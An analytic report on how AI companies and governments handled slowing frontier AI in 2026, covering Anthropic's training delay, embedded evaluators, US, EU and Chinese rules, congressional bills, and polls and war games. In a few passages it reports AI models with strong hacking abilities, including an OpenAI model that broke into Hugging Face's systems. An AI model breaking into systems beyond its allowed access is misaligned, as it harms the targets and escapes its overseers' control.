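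OpenAI made one substantial sacrifice when it put off its stock market listing beyond 2026 while it continued its safety work, as ABC News reported in mid-September. Anthropic went ahead with its own listing.

On 29 September the White House followed with a voluntary Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei writes that it advocated industry-wide steps similar to the embedded evaluators he had promised at Anthropic. Government endorsement may make it awkward for a company to refuse, but a voluntary accord cannot stop a company from withdrawing later.

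### Evaluators inside the companies

The clearest case of one company copying another involves embedded evaluators. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting them without waiting for its rivals, and promised to provide offices, access badges and company laptops to these outside assessors. Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same.

Both companies followed through within about two months. Anthropic announced in an October update on independent evaluators that six METR staff had employee-like access. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other research organisations, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each working within an agreed scope.

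Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. OpenAI's assessors publish independently, though the company can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

In its November assessment of Anthropic, METR was free to publish its finding of acceleration and to add that the company's August risk report had understated it. But Anthropic redacted evidence that it reasonably feared might help other developers speed up. A rival deciding whether to slow down therefore has to trust METR's summary, which could come too late if publication is delayed. A law could solve part of this problem by requiring that the full evidence go to a regulator instead of to competitors.

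### Anthropic's wait and delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining of its next generation of models from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company would use the time to protect the new model's parameters from theft and improve its alignment. No incident had prompted the decision. If progress was still unsatisfactory in January, Anthropic would wait longer.

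Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait between training any model that advances the frontier and using that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei called this an experiment, and the wait could get longer (The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026)).

As a third measure, Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because it first wanted better classifiers, which are software that detects attempts to misuse a model (Eadicicco 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This pause reduces the danger from customers but does not necessarily slow development, because the company can keep using the models itself. It may even widen the gap between the models Anthropic has and those everyone else can see.

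Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff from capability work to safety in the preceding months, and was now moving more than 100 others. A hundred people is about 2% of the company by its July employee count, but the group includes several of its most senior capability researchers. 爱范儿's *刚刚，Claude 宣布推迟新模型训练，ChatGPT 也开始劝大家别卷了* (2026) adds that Anthropic has begun to assess how major new algorithms affect alignment and monitoring before using them in training. If that became routine, it could matter more than a single delay, because better algorithms are what most easily weaken a limit on compute.

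Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. At the pace METR measured in November, the length of task that models can complete grows by about 30% in six weeks and about 9% in two. A delay of that length could move Anthropic out of first place among American companies, but it is short compared with the year or two that Amodei thinks safety research needs. If there are six more generations of models, as Häggström assumes, the 14-day waits would add up to only 84 days.

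OpenAI responded the same day with *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and its president, Greg Brockman. They proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with the limits rising as safety improved. They also pointed to their own pause in September. This supported Amodei's general aim, but proposing future limits is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than accepting a delay. Google DeepMind had meanwhile been advertising the kind of progress that worries Amodei. On 29 November it credited self-improvement for a large improvement in its Gemini models.

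### Did anything slow down?

Each company held back part of its work and left itself free to continue with the rest.

| Step | What the company held back | What it could continue |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run for longer | Smaller training runs |
| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most powerful models | Sales of GPT-6 Astra |
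| Anthropic, autumn | General release of new frontier models | Internal use of those models |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of the next generation for at least six weeks | Reinforcement learning on models it had already pretrained |
| Anthropic, November | Use of each new frontier model for capability research for 14 days | The same research with older models |

OpenAI delayed Astra, and Anthropic postponed several launches. But the government caused other delays that summer, including a several-week suspension of two Claude models, so a gap between releases does not by itself show that a company chose to hold back.

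Spending shows no obvious sign of a slowdown. Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November raised $81 billion, the most of any listing on record, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The company now has far more money to spend on both safety and chips. OpenAI's decision to postpone its own listing is better evidence of restraint, because OpenAI gave up a chance to raise money.

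Measured progress had not slowed either. METR found in late November that time horizons were still doubling about every 3.6 months, despite OpenAI's pauses in August and September. This is a weak test of the pauses' effect, because cancelling training in August mostly affects models that would have been released later. November's figures also could not reflect a delay that had just begun. Results from the first half of 2027 will be more informative, though the effects of the pauses will be hard to separate from those of other changes.

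### Competition or example

These events can be read as evidence that competition defeats unilateral limits. The revised safety policies are the most direct support for this reading, because the companies themselves cited their rivals' behaviour as a reason for weakening their promises. Anthropic's waiting period also supports it. Amodei thinks a law should impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on everyone, but Anthropic has adopted one of 14 days. The difference of 46 to 76 days is a rough measure of the extra delay Anthropic thinks it can't accept unless its rivals do too, although a company trying out a new rule might start with a short period anyway.

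Amodei prefers the opposite reading, which he calls a "race to the top", in which a company that behaves well and still succeeds pressures others to match it. OpenAI's adoption of embedded evaluators fits this reading well, and so does the timing of the early safety policies. OpenAI published its policy three months after Anthropic, and Google DeepMind published its own eight months after Anthropic. But the companies also faced other pressures to take these steps. Governments were asking for safety policies in 2023, and both the Hugging Face incident and the White House accord made outside evaluators harder to refuse.

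Weaker promises may spread in the same way. Anthropic added its clause about careless rivals in October 2024, Google DeepMind made its safeguards conditional on others' in February 2025, and OpenAI added its own clause in April 2025. The companies may have reached the same idea independently, but if they influenced one another, a leading company's example can lower standards as well as raise them.

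The two readings also suit different interests. If competition makes unilateral restraint futile, companies don't have to explain why they keep building systems they describe as dangerous, and the responsibility passes to governments. Companies that could comply with a common rule more easily than their smaller rivals would also gain an advantage from the rule itself. OpenAI has a further reason not to treat competition simply as the problem, because Altman and Brockman credit it in their November essay with driving progress, giving people choice and helping to prevent a concentration of power.

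If a company's example leads rivals to raise their standards, Anthropic has a reason to stay at the frontier. Amodei writes that the race to the top works better for the leading company, though he admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. This argument also helps Anthropic's business if customers and recruits reward caution. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day he announced the six-week delay. Investors may have been reacting to other news, but they did not regard the delay as a disaster. However, Hornstein reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the two companies' pledges worried some startups that depend on them.

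The evidence favours the first reading for anything that costs a company much time. Companies seem to have followed each other's example most readily on evaluators, who can monitor a company's work without slowing it down. No company has yet sustained a long pause while a close rival moved ahead. The first test will come in January, if Anthropic is still dissatisfied with its safety work and OpenAI or Google has released a better model. An extension then would be strong evidence that a company can hold back alone, and a matching 14-day wait at OpenAI or Google would be the best evidence so far that others will follow.

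## What governments did with rules on frontier AI when they feared falling behind

AI companies have said that only a government can make them all slow down. American, European and Chinese officials have written many rules for AI since 2023. Most of those in force make developers disclose what they are doing, few let officials stop a model, and none caps training.

### Biden's order and its repeal

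President Biden's executive order of October 2023 brought compute thresholds into American rules. It covered training runs above 10²⁶ operations, runs above 10²³ on mainly biological data, and clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second, roughly 100,000 H100s. Developers had to report their training plans, security and safety test results to the government, but the order gave officials no power to stop a run. The Commerce Department proposed collecting the reports every quarter but never finalized the rule.

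Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. Three days later he made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". His party's 2024 platform had already promised repeal, partly because it said the order imposed left-wing ideas, so rivalry was not the only motive. Reporting is a small burden for developers, so ending it can hardly have affected the race with China. The episode is better evidence that a new president can easily undo a rule Congress never passed than that competition weakens rules.

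### California and New York

In August 2024 California's legislature passed a much stronger bill, SB 1047, for models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost over $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed the ability to shut it down completely. The bill would also have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm, and the state's attorney general could have sued violators.

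Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it covered models based on their size and cost and so could miss a small but dangerous one. He also noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. OpenAI had warned that the bill would drive engineers out of the state, and wanted federal rules that would protect America's lead. Competition with China was therefore part of the argument, but a governor had more immediate reason to worry about companies moving to Texas.

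A year later Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53. It requires large developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers must also report serious incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and the state cannot block a release. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that state bills generally shifted from liability towards transparency after SB 1047, partly because of the controversy over that bill.

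New York's RAISE Act changed in much the same way. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban, cut the maximum fine to $3 million and brought most of the text into line with SB 53. The law takes effect in January 2027. Illinois has since passed a frontier AI law too. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American think tank AEI, describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

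The 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in these laws is already a problem. If most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less compute than that to train, as McCandlish said, then duties that apply to each model above the threshold don't cover most of them.

### Europe and China

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP carries systemic risk. Its developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover and demand that they restrict or withdraw a model.

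Fear of falling behind has weakened other parts of the Act. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause to protect Europe's competitiveness. The Commission refused to delay the duties on the largest models, but in November it proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, by up to 16 months.

Europe loses relatively little by being strict with frontier developers, because most of them are American. The Commission can regulate the sale of models in Europe but not their training, so a company could probably train a model in Texas and use it only for its own research without coming under the Act.

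China's main rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, have no compute threshold. Companies must register public services with the internet regulator, pass a security assessment and keep output within the state's limits on speech. The regulator can have a service suspended. An earlier draft would have made companies guarantee that their training data was accurate. The final version asked only for effective measures to improve accuracy and exempted research that companies do not offer to the public, perhaps because Chinese companies were then trying to catch up with ChatGPT. A Chinese developer can therefore train a model of any size as long as it keeps the model private.

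| Rule | Compute threshold | Main duties | Can officials stop a model? | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | 10²⁶ FLOP; 10²³ for biological data | Report training, security and tests | No | Revoked January 2025 |
| China's generative AI measures, 2023 | None | Register, pass assessment, control content | Yes, if it serves the public | In force |
| California SB 1047, 2024 | 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million | Shutdown capability, safety plan, audits | Yes, through the courts | Vetoed |
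| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10²⁵ FLOP | Test, reduce risks, report incidents | Yes, if sold in the EU | In force |
| California SB 53, 2025 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Publish framework, report incidents | No | In force |
| New York RAISE Act, 2025 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Similar to SB 53 | No, after amendment | Starts January 2027 |

Nearly all governments kept their disclosure rules. Those that also kept the power to stop a model either regulated mostly foreign developers, as in Europe, or already controlled what companies could publish, as in China.

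### Washington against the states

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives voted to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Supporters argued that a patchwork of state rules would help China win. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* describes how a Senate committee rewrote the plan to fit the Senate's budget rules, so that states that did not comply would lose broadband money. The full Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. In December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and again threatening to withhold broadband money. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later.

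Congress has since become less hostile to state laws. In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft called the Great American AI Act, which would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Bullock considered it the best federal framework so far, but thought it would do more harm than good because it would override so many state laws.

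### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026 Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI, none of which would override stronger state laws. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) describes the July version, which covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Under that version, the commerce secretary could have suspended the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning a present or impending danger of harm such as 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. A provisional order would have lasted 45 days and a final one 90,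 so the government could have stopped a model for 135 days before needing a new finding.

A company that ignored those orders could have been fined up to $10 million a day per violation. The maximum fine for one violation lasting 135 days would have been $1.35 billion, less than 2% of what Anthropic raised in its stock market listing. Wilful violations would also have been a crime, which executives would probably fear more than a fine. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that Trahan's November revision made the bill a minimum standard for the states and added recursive self-improvement as a type of catastrophic risk.

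Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get a licence for each advanced model before releasing it. Hashim and colleagues say the act has no rule on how fast capabilities may grow, and they call SAFE AI the first bill to deal directly with pacing.

The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. Its regulator could require limits on "the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing a model, which could include compute. It could also require enough human oversight to rule out fully automated AI research. Of the three bills, this one comes closest to a binding limit on training. Violators would face civil penalties, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

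SAFE AI's emergency powers would take effect almost immediately, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, the limits on growth could not start until about July 2028. At the pace METR measured in November, the length of tasks that models can complete would double five times in those 18 months, a 32-fold increase.

Members of Congress have also proposed narrower and broader measures. A bill from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in an emergency (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would permanently ban superintelligence and create a cabinet department to police the industry (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026). A draft Senate bill would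 let the federal government block models and would override state laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

### Why none is law

The simplest reason is a lack of time. MONITOR and the text of SAFE AI appeared only in early December, and unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January. Older bills have also moved slowly. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor.

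Democrats won both chambers in November and are preparing bills on independent testing and liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). But Trump could veto the bills, and an override needs two-thirds of each chamber. The SAFE AI bill has one Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy. Even supporters of regulation present it as a way for the United States to stay ahead. Obernolte said the July FRONTIER Act would ensure that the country "remains the global leader in AI" (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)).

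In November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed a lawsuit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, Claims Journal reported. They want a judge to use California's laws against unfair business practices to block further development of the most advanced models. A win would bind the biggest American companies without a vote in Congress, but it would not bind Chinese companies, and judges may be reluctant to decide such a large question under consumer law.

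California may act first. In November, a report commissioned by Newsom called for giving the state power to cap recursive self-improvement and order emergency shutdowns. His elected successor, Xavier Becerra, promised to start working on it in January. On the first day of the new session, legislators introduced SB 27, which would cap the share of compute that goes to frontier research. Lifland and colleagues note that its limits would start on 1 April 2027, about 15 months before the limits in SAFE AI could take effect.

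Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, endorses SB 27 but says he would not have endorsed such a bill a year earlier because he feared the state would implement it badly or too aggressively. He now thinks AI is improving too fast to wait for Congress. Another bill, SB 11, would impose an outright moratorium. A federal override could still undo any of these bills, and Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) warns that the Great American AI Act could conflict with some of them if Congress revives it.

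### What Trump said and what his administration did

Trump's statements about AI risk have changed from month to month. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Later that month he said of regulation that he would "leave it exactly where it is" (Mills, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, 2026). In early November he told reporters that he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. On 19 November he rejected global regulation of AI (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

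His administration has meanwhile intervened more forcefully than any American AI law provides for. The Commerce Department used an export law to shut down two Anthropic models because of their hacking abilities, a use of the law that the Office of Rep. Lieu calls awkward. Hashim and colleagues write that MONITOR's licences would in effect formalise how the administration already handles releases. In October the White House set up a Super Intelligence Force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. By early December the force had given frontier developers until the end of that month to hire outside safety auditors.

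Bullock traces the change to April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model. Until then, the White House had mostly dismissed AI's security risks and concentrated on overriding state laws.

The president's officials can therefore now decide whether to stop a model, a power that state legislators gave up in 2025. They can act within days, whereas a new regulator might need a year or more to start work. But companies cannot predict what the officials will forbid, and the next administration could stop using the power. China could not rely on a restriction lasting, since the president could lift it as part of a trade deal.

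A weak law could reduce the government's existing powers. The July FRONTIER Act would have let federal officials restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophe only through the act's own emergency orders. Hashim (2026) similarly argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that a draft Anthropic circulated to lawmakers could make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is today.

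### Two summits with Xi

Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they agreed to set up a channel for AI safety and to call the technology "super intelligence". Mills describes a weaker agreement to continue an AI dialogue and discuss a way of notifying each other about incidents. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the meeting had produced "no specific new AI developments". By either account, the two governments did not agree to limit AI training.

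In November they met again in Shenzhen and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), which gives no details. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC afterwards that the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Voice of America found no mention of this in the written statements released after the talks, and Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

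Biden and Xi put more in writing in November 2024, when both governments' accounts of their meeting said that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen understanding covers far more decisions, but an official trying to hold the other side to it could cite only a television interview.

The incident channel is still worth having. If an American model broke into Chinese systems, as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, a quick explanation could stop Beijing from treating the break-in as an attack. Officials who handle accidents together might also build some of the trust that inspections would need. But such talks are fragile. The Biden administration's one formal AI dialogue with China, in Geneva in May 2024, led to no agreement. The current dialogue depends partly on a trade truce that runs out in January, though both leaders have said they want to extend it.

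### What Chinese officials and scholars say

Xi sounds more favourable to limits than Trump does. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that at the White House in September Xi urged that AI stay "under human control", while Trump resisted curbs. Vice-premier Ding Xuexiang presented safety as a condition for going fast, saying at Davos in January 2025 that a driver cannot press the accelerator with confidence unless the brakes work. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and proposed a new international organisation for AI cooperation.

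China does not propose a cap on training or offer to admit inspectors in any of these statements. It also gives up little by making them, because a country that is behind gains time if the leader slows down. When Amodei proposed a slowdown that would have kept the American lead and the chip controls, China's commerce ministry attacked the proposal.

Some Chinese scientists have gone further than their government. In March 2024 a group that included the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue Lan signed a statement in Beijing with Western colleagues. The signatories said that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, and called for governments to register training runs above certain compute or capability thresholds. Several of the Chinese signatories advise officials, so officials in Beijing are at least familiar with the idea of a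 compute threshold. But the signatories asked for each country to register its own runs, which would be a much smaller concession for China than letting Americans into its data centres.

China's record on inspection in other fields is mixed. Its chemical plants admit international inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but in July 2024 it suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States over American arms sales to Taiwan. China therefore seems able to accept foreign inspectors in a commercial industry, as long as the rules apply to everyone and the subject does not involve Taiwan. AI chips may not meet the second condition, because most of them come from Taiwan.

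### Was rivalry the reason?

American politicians cited China at almost every stage of AI policymaking, but fear of falling behind only partly explains what they did. In December 2025 Trump attacked state AI laws, citing American leadership, and the same week he announced that Nvidia could sell H200 chips to China. A government whose main concern was staying ahead of China would probably have attacked the state laws without allowing the chip sales.

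Lobbying explains both decisions better, since AI companies wanted fewer rules and Nvidia wanted the sales. A political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman started in 2025 with more than $100 million. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. But lobbying cannot be the whole explanation either, because the companies had even more money in late 2026, when the bills became much stronger.

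US politicians changed course because they had less doubt about the danger. China was no less of a rival in December 2026 than a year earlier, but models had since shown exceptional hacking skills and broken into other companies' systems. Within eight months of the Mythos announcement, the White House was restricting models and members of both parties were sponsoring bills for emergency powers. This is encouraging for supporters of a limit, because it suggests that politicians can set aside their fear of China once they take the danger seriously. But the evidence is limited to emergency powers and audits, which only occasionally slow a company down.

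Federalism and poor drafting mattered too. Because of the fight over state laws, the Great American AI Act lost support from people who liked the rest of it. Newsom's objection to judging models by size had some merit, as the small size of many recent Claude models confirms. But a governor who wanted a strong law could have asked for a better threshold, and Newsom signed a law with the same threshold a year later, after legislators removed the power to stop a model.

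Fear of falling behind probably matters most for rules that would significantly slow AI development, and no government has yet enacted one. SB 27 may be the first serious test. If California's legislators weaken it, the provisions they remove will be better evidence of their motives than the reasons they give. Legislators worried about China would probably cut the limits on research compute, which slow American companies down, and keep the safety spending and outside checks. If they cut the outside checks too, lobbying would be the likelier cause.

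## Surveys, war games and forecasts: would support for a limit last?

Voters have never lived under a rule that significantly slowed AI development, so nobody knows how they would react to one. Polls show how many people like the idea, and how much their support depends on China or on the alternatives pollsters offer. War games provide some evidence about officials, who would have to decide whether to keep to a limit when they suspected a rival of cheating.

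### Most Americans think AI is moving too fast

Between 24 and 28 September 2026, AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 American adults about the pace of AI in their country. Of these, 64% answered "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow" (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). The share who thought AI was developing too quickly was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The margin of error for the full sample was 2.9 percentage points. Respondents came from a panel recruited by random sampling, which is more reliable than asking volunteers.

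The result probably reflects more than passing alarm after Amodei, Altman and Musk called for slower development about two weeks before the interviews. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives almost the same figure, 63%, for February. Pew let people answer "not sure", and 16% did. Only 19% chose "about right" and 2% "too slowly", fewer than in the AP-NORC poll. People without a firm opinion may therefore pick one of those two answers when they have to choose, which would leave the share who think AI is moving too fast about the same. An Economist/YouGov poll in May put that share at 71%, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026).

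These questions measure unease more than support for any policy. A person who thinks AI is moving too fast may want the government to cap training or to retrain workers. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults called protecting workers extremely or very important, and roughly as many wanted the government to keep AI under human control.

### Slowing down is more popular than stopping

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked respondents in late September what American AI companies should do and gave them four possible answers. Of those respondents, 47% wanted the companies to slow down, and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

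The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) provides the clearest evidence on how wording affects support. It reports an online poll of 1,007 likely voters in June. The institute asked the same people to choose between three policies, two at a time. One was a ban, which would make it illegal "for the time being" to build AI more powerful than today's, until further research had proved it safe. Another was guardrails, which would make safety and security measures compulsory for the most advanced models.

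| Choice offered | First policy | Second policy | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 19% |
| Ban or guardrails | 21% | 66% | 13% |

The same respondents' support for the same ban fell from 63% to 21% when the alternative was guardrails instead of no regulation, so a campaigner could truthfully quote either figure.

In the same poll, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they could demonstrate control over it. Only 21% preferred a similar ban when the alternative was guardrails, but this question offered no milder rule, and people tend to agree with statements that sound reasonable. The same effect may explain why Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) found that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause. The survey was for the Future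 of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI. Mousicos (2026) reports in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that a later study by the same firm found that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

A licence with safety tests would resemble the popular guardrails, and the draft treaty's halt would resemble the ban. Speed limits such as California's SB 27 fall somewhere between. Support for a halt could therefore be fragile even after the halt became law, because opponents could offer to replace it with guardrails instead of arguing to leave AI unregulated. That offer might be enough to win over most of the halt's supporters.

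### What happens when China is in the question

Most Americans accept a delay when nobody else gains from it. In May 2025, 77% wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right even if that delayed breakthroughs, according to Axios' *Americans to business* (2025). In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI development, and 9% opposed them.

Questions about China give less consistent results. Balara (2025), in *Fox News Poll*, reports that about eight in ten voters preferred careful development to manage risks, while two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. The careful option mentioned no drawback, whereas the equivalent option in a May 2026 survey was safe and well-regulated AI even if China developed faster. *Poll: Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda* (2026) reports that Trump voters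 who identify with his MAGA movement split evenly, with 42% choosing safety and 42% speed with fewer safeguards. Among his other voters, 54% chose safety. The Fox poll covered all voters, not just Trump's, so the wording probably explains only part of the difference.

*China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a September poll for Politico in which 63% of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Change Research, 2026) reports an April poll that made voters choose, and a majority preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead. Together, these polls suggest that around half the electorate might support a limit on American companies alone, far fewer than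 the 86% who back safety standards.

Many Americans want both AI safety rules and a national lead in AI. In a Gallup survey, at least 79% of every political group favoured keeping rules for AI safety and data security, and 79% of all adults thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. If 79% of adults hold each view, at least 58% must hold both. A limit that binds only American companies would eventually force these people to choose between safety and the lead. A limit that also bound China and preserved the American lead would avoid that choice, but China has little reason to accept it.

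The closest question to an international limit was about shared safety standards for advanced AI. The AI Policy Institute told respondents that critics feared such agreements could slow the United States while "adversaries like China" continued without restrictions, but 55% still supported the standards and 26% opposed them. That is a fairly good result for an agreement with other countries, although the question did not mention Chinese inspectors in American data centres, which would probably be much less popular.

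### Why support may not turn into votes

Most people who support a limit may not base their vote on it. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), from the November midterm elections, about four in ten voters named the economy as the country's most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy. That leaves about three in ten for every other issue, including AI. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 74% expected AI to become a more important political issue, but people can be wrong about what they will care about.

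The American campaign for a nuclear freeze in the early 1980s is a warning against relying on broad public support for a limit. Large majorities told pollsters that the United States and the Soviet Union should both stop building nuclear weapons, and hundreds of thousands of people marched through New York in June 1982. Support fell sharply when pollsters added that the Soviet Union might be left ahead or might cheat. In 1984 Walter Mondale, who backed the freeze, lost 49 states to Ronald Reagan, who opposed it. Most voters cared more about other issues, though they had not necessarily changed their minds about the freeze.

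Data centres could make AI a more urgent issue, because people can see them and sometimes live next to them. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that big majorities of voters opposed having them built in their communities. This opposition depends on the alternative. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, voters preferred no new local data centres to data centres without AI regulation by 57% to 21%, but they preferred data centres with guardrails to no new ones by 47% to 38%.

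Local opposition to data centres is a poor substitute for public support for a training limit, because a company blocked in one town can build in another and train the same model there. A cap that left existing data centres running would also do little for people who object to the buildings. But these people and supporters of a training limit could work together on a law restricting new construction, as long as they agreed on what should end the restriction.

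A limit would also face concentrated opposition from chipmakers and AI companies. They would know exactly how much money it cost them, while the benefit to voters would be that a catastrophe did not happen. If about 40% of the stock market is tied to AI, as Axios reported, and a limit cut the value of those shares by a quarter, the whole market would fall by about 10% even if other shares held their value. The poll questions described the downside as delay or a lost lead, so the answers give little idea of how people would respond to smaller pensions.

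Low public trust is another weakness. Labow reports that 23% of adults trusted Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted Republicans more and 39% trusted neither party. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. The near tie between the parties helps, because a limit not identified with either party is more likely to survive a change of government. But someone would eventually have to declare it safe to lift the limit, and much of the public might believe neither politicians nor AI companies.

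### Opinion in Europe and China

British opinion looks similar to American opinion, with milder rules more popular than stricter ones. In January 2025, YouGov surveyed 2,344 British adults for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence. It found that 60% favoured outlawing AI smarter than humans and 87% favoured a law making developers prove their systems safe before release.

Evidence from China is much thinner. In a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Ipsos notes that its Chinese sample is more urban, educated and connected than the general population, and some people may have hesitated to criticise a technology that their government promotes. People who like AI products can also want a limit on dangerous ones. Still, the result suggests that China's leaders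 face less public pressure to slow down than American politicians do. They also need less public support to keep a limit in force, so whether it lasted there would depend mostly on what a few leaders believed.

### What players do in war games

In a tabletop exercise, people play governments or companies responding to an invented crisis. These exercises can show how much players value winning a race, because each player has to choose between racing and restraint while the others are also choosing.

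Intelligence Rising is one of the longest-running AI war games. Teams represent the American and Chinese governments and leading AI companies, and decide what research to fund and which policies to adopt as AI becomes more powerful. In 2024 Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues described what facilitators had learned from 43 games over four years. International agreements came up repeatedly, as did doubts about whether they would hold. Cybersecurity was often critical, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game. The draft agreements try to address much the same weaknesses with inspectors and penalties. The account relies on the facilitators' experience, so it is better evidence of how agreements get into trouble than of how often they succeed.

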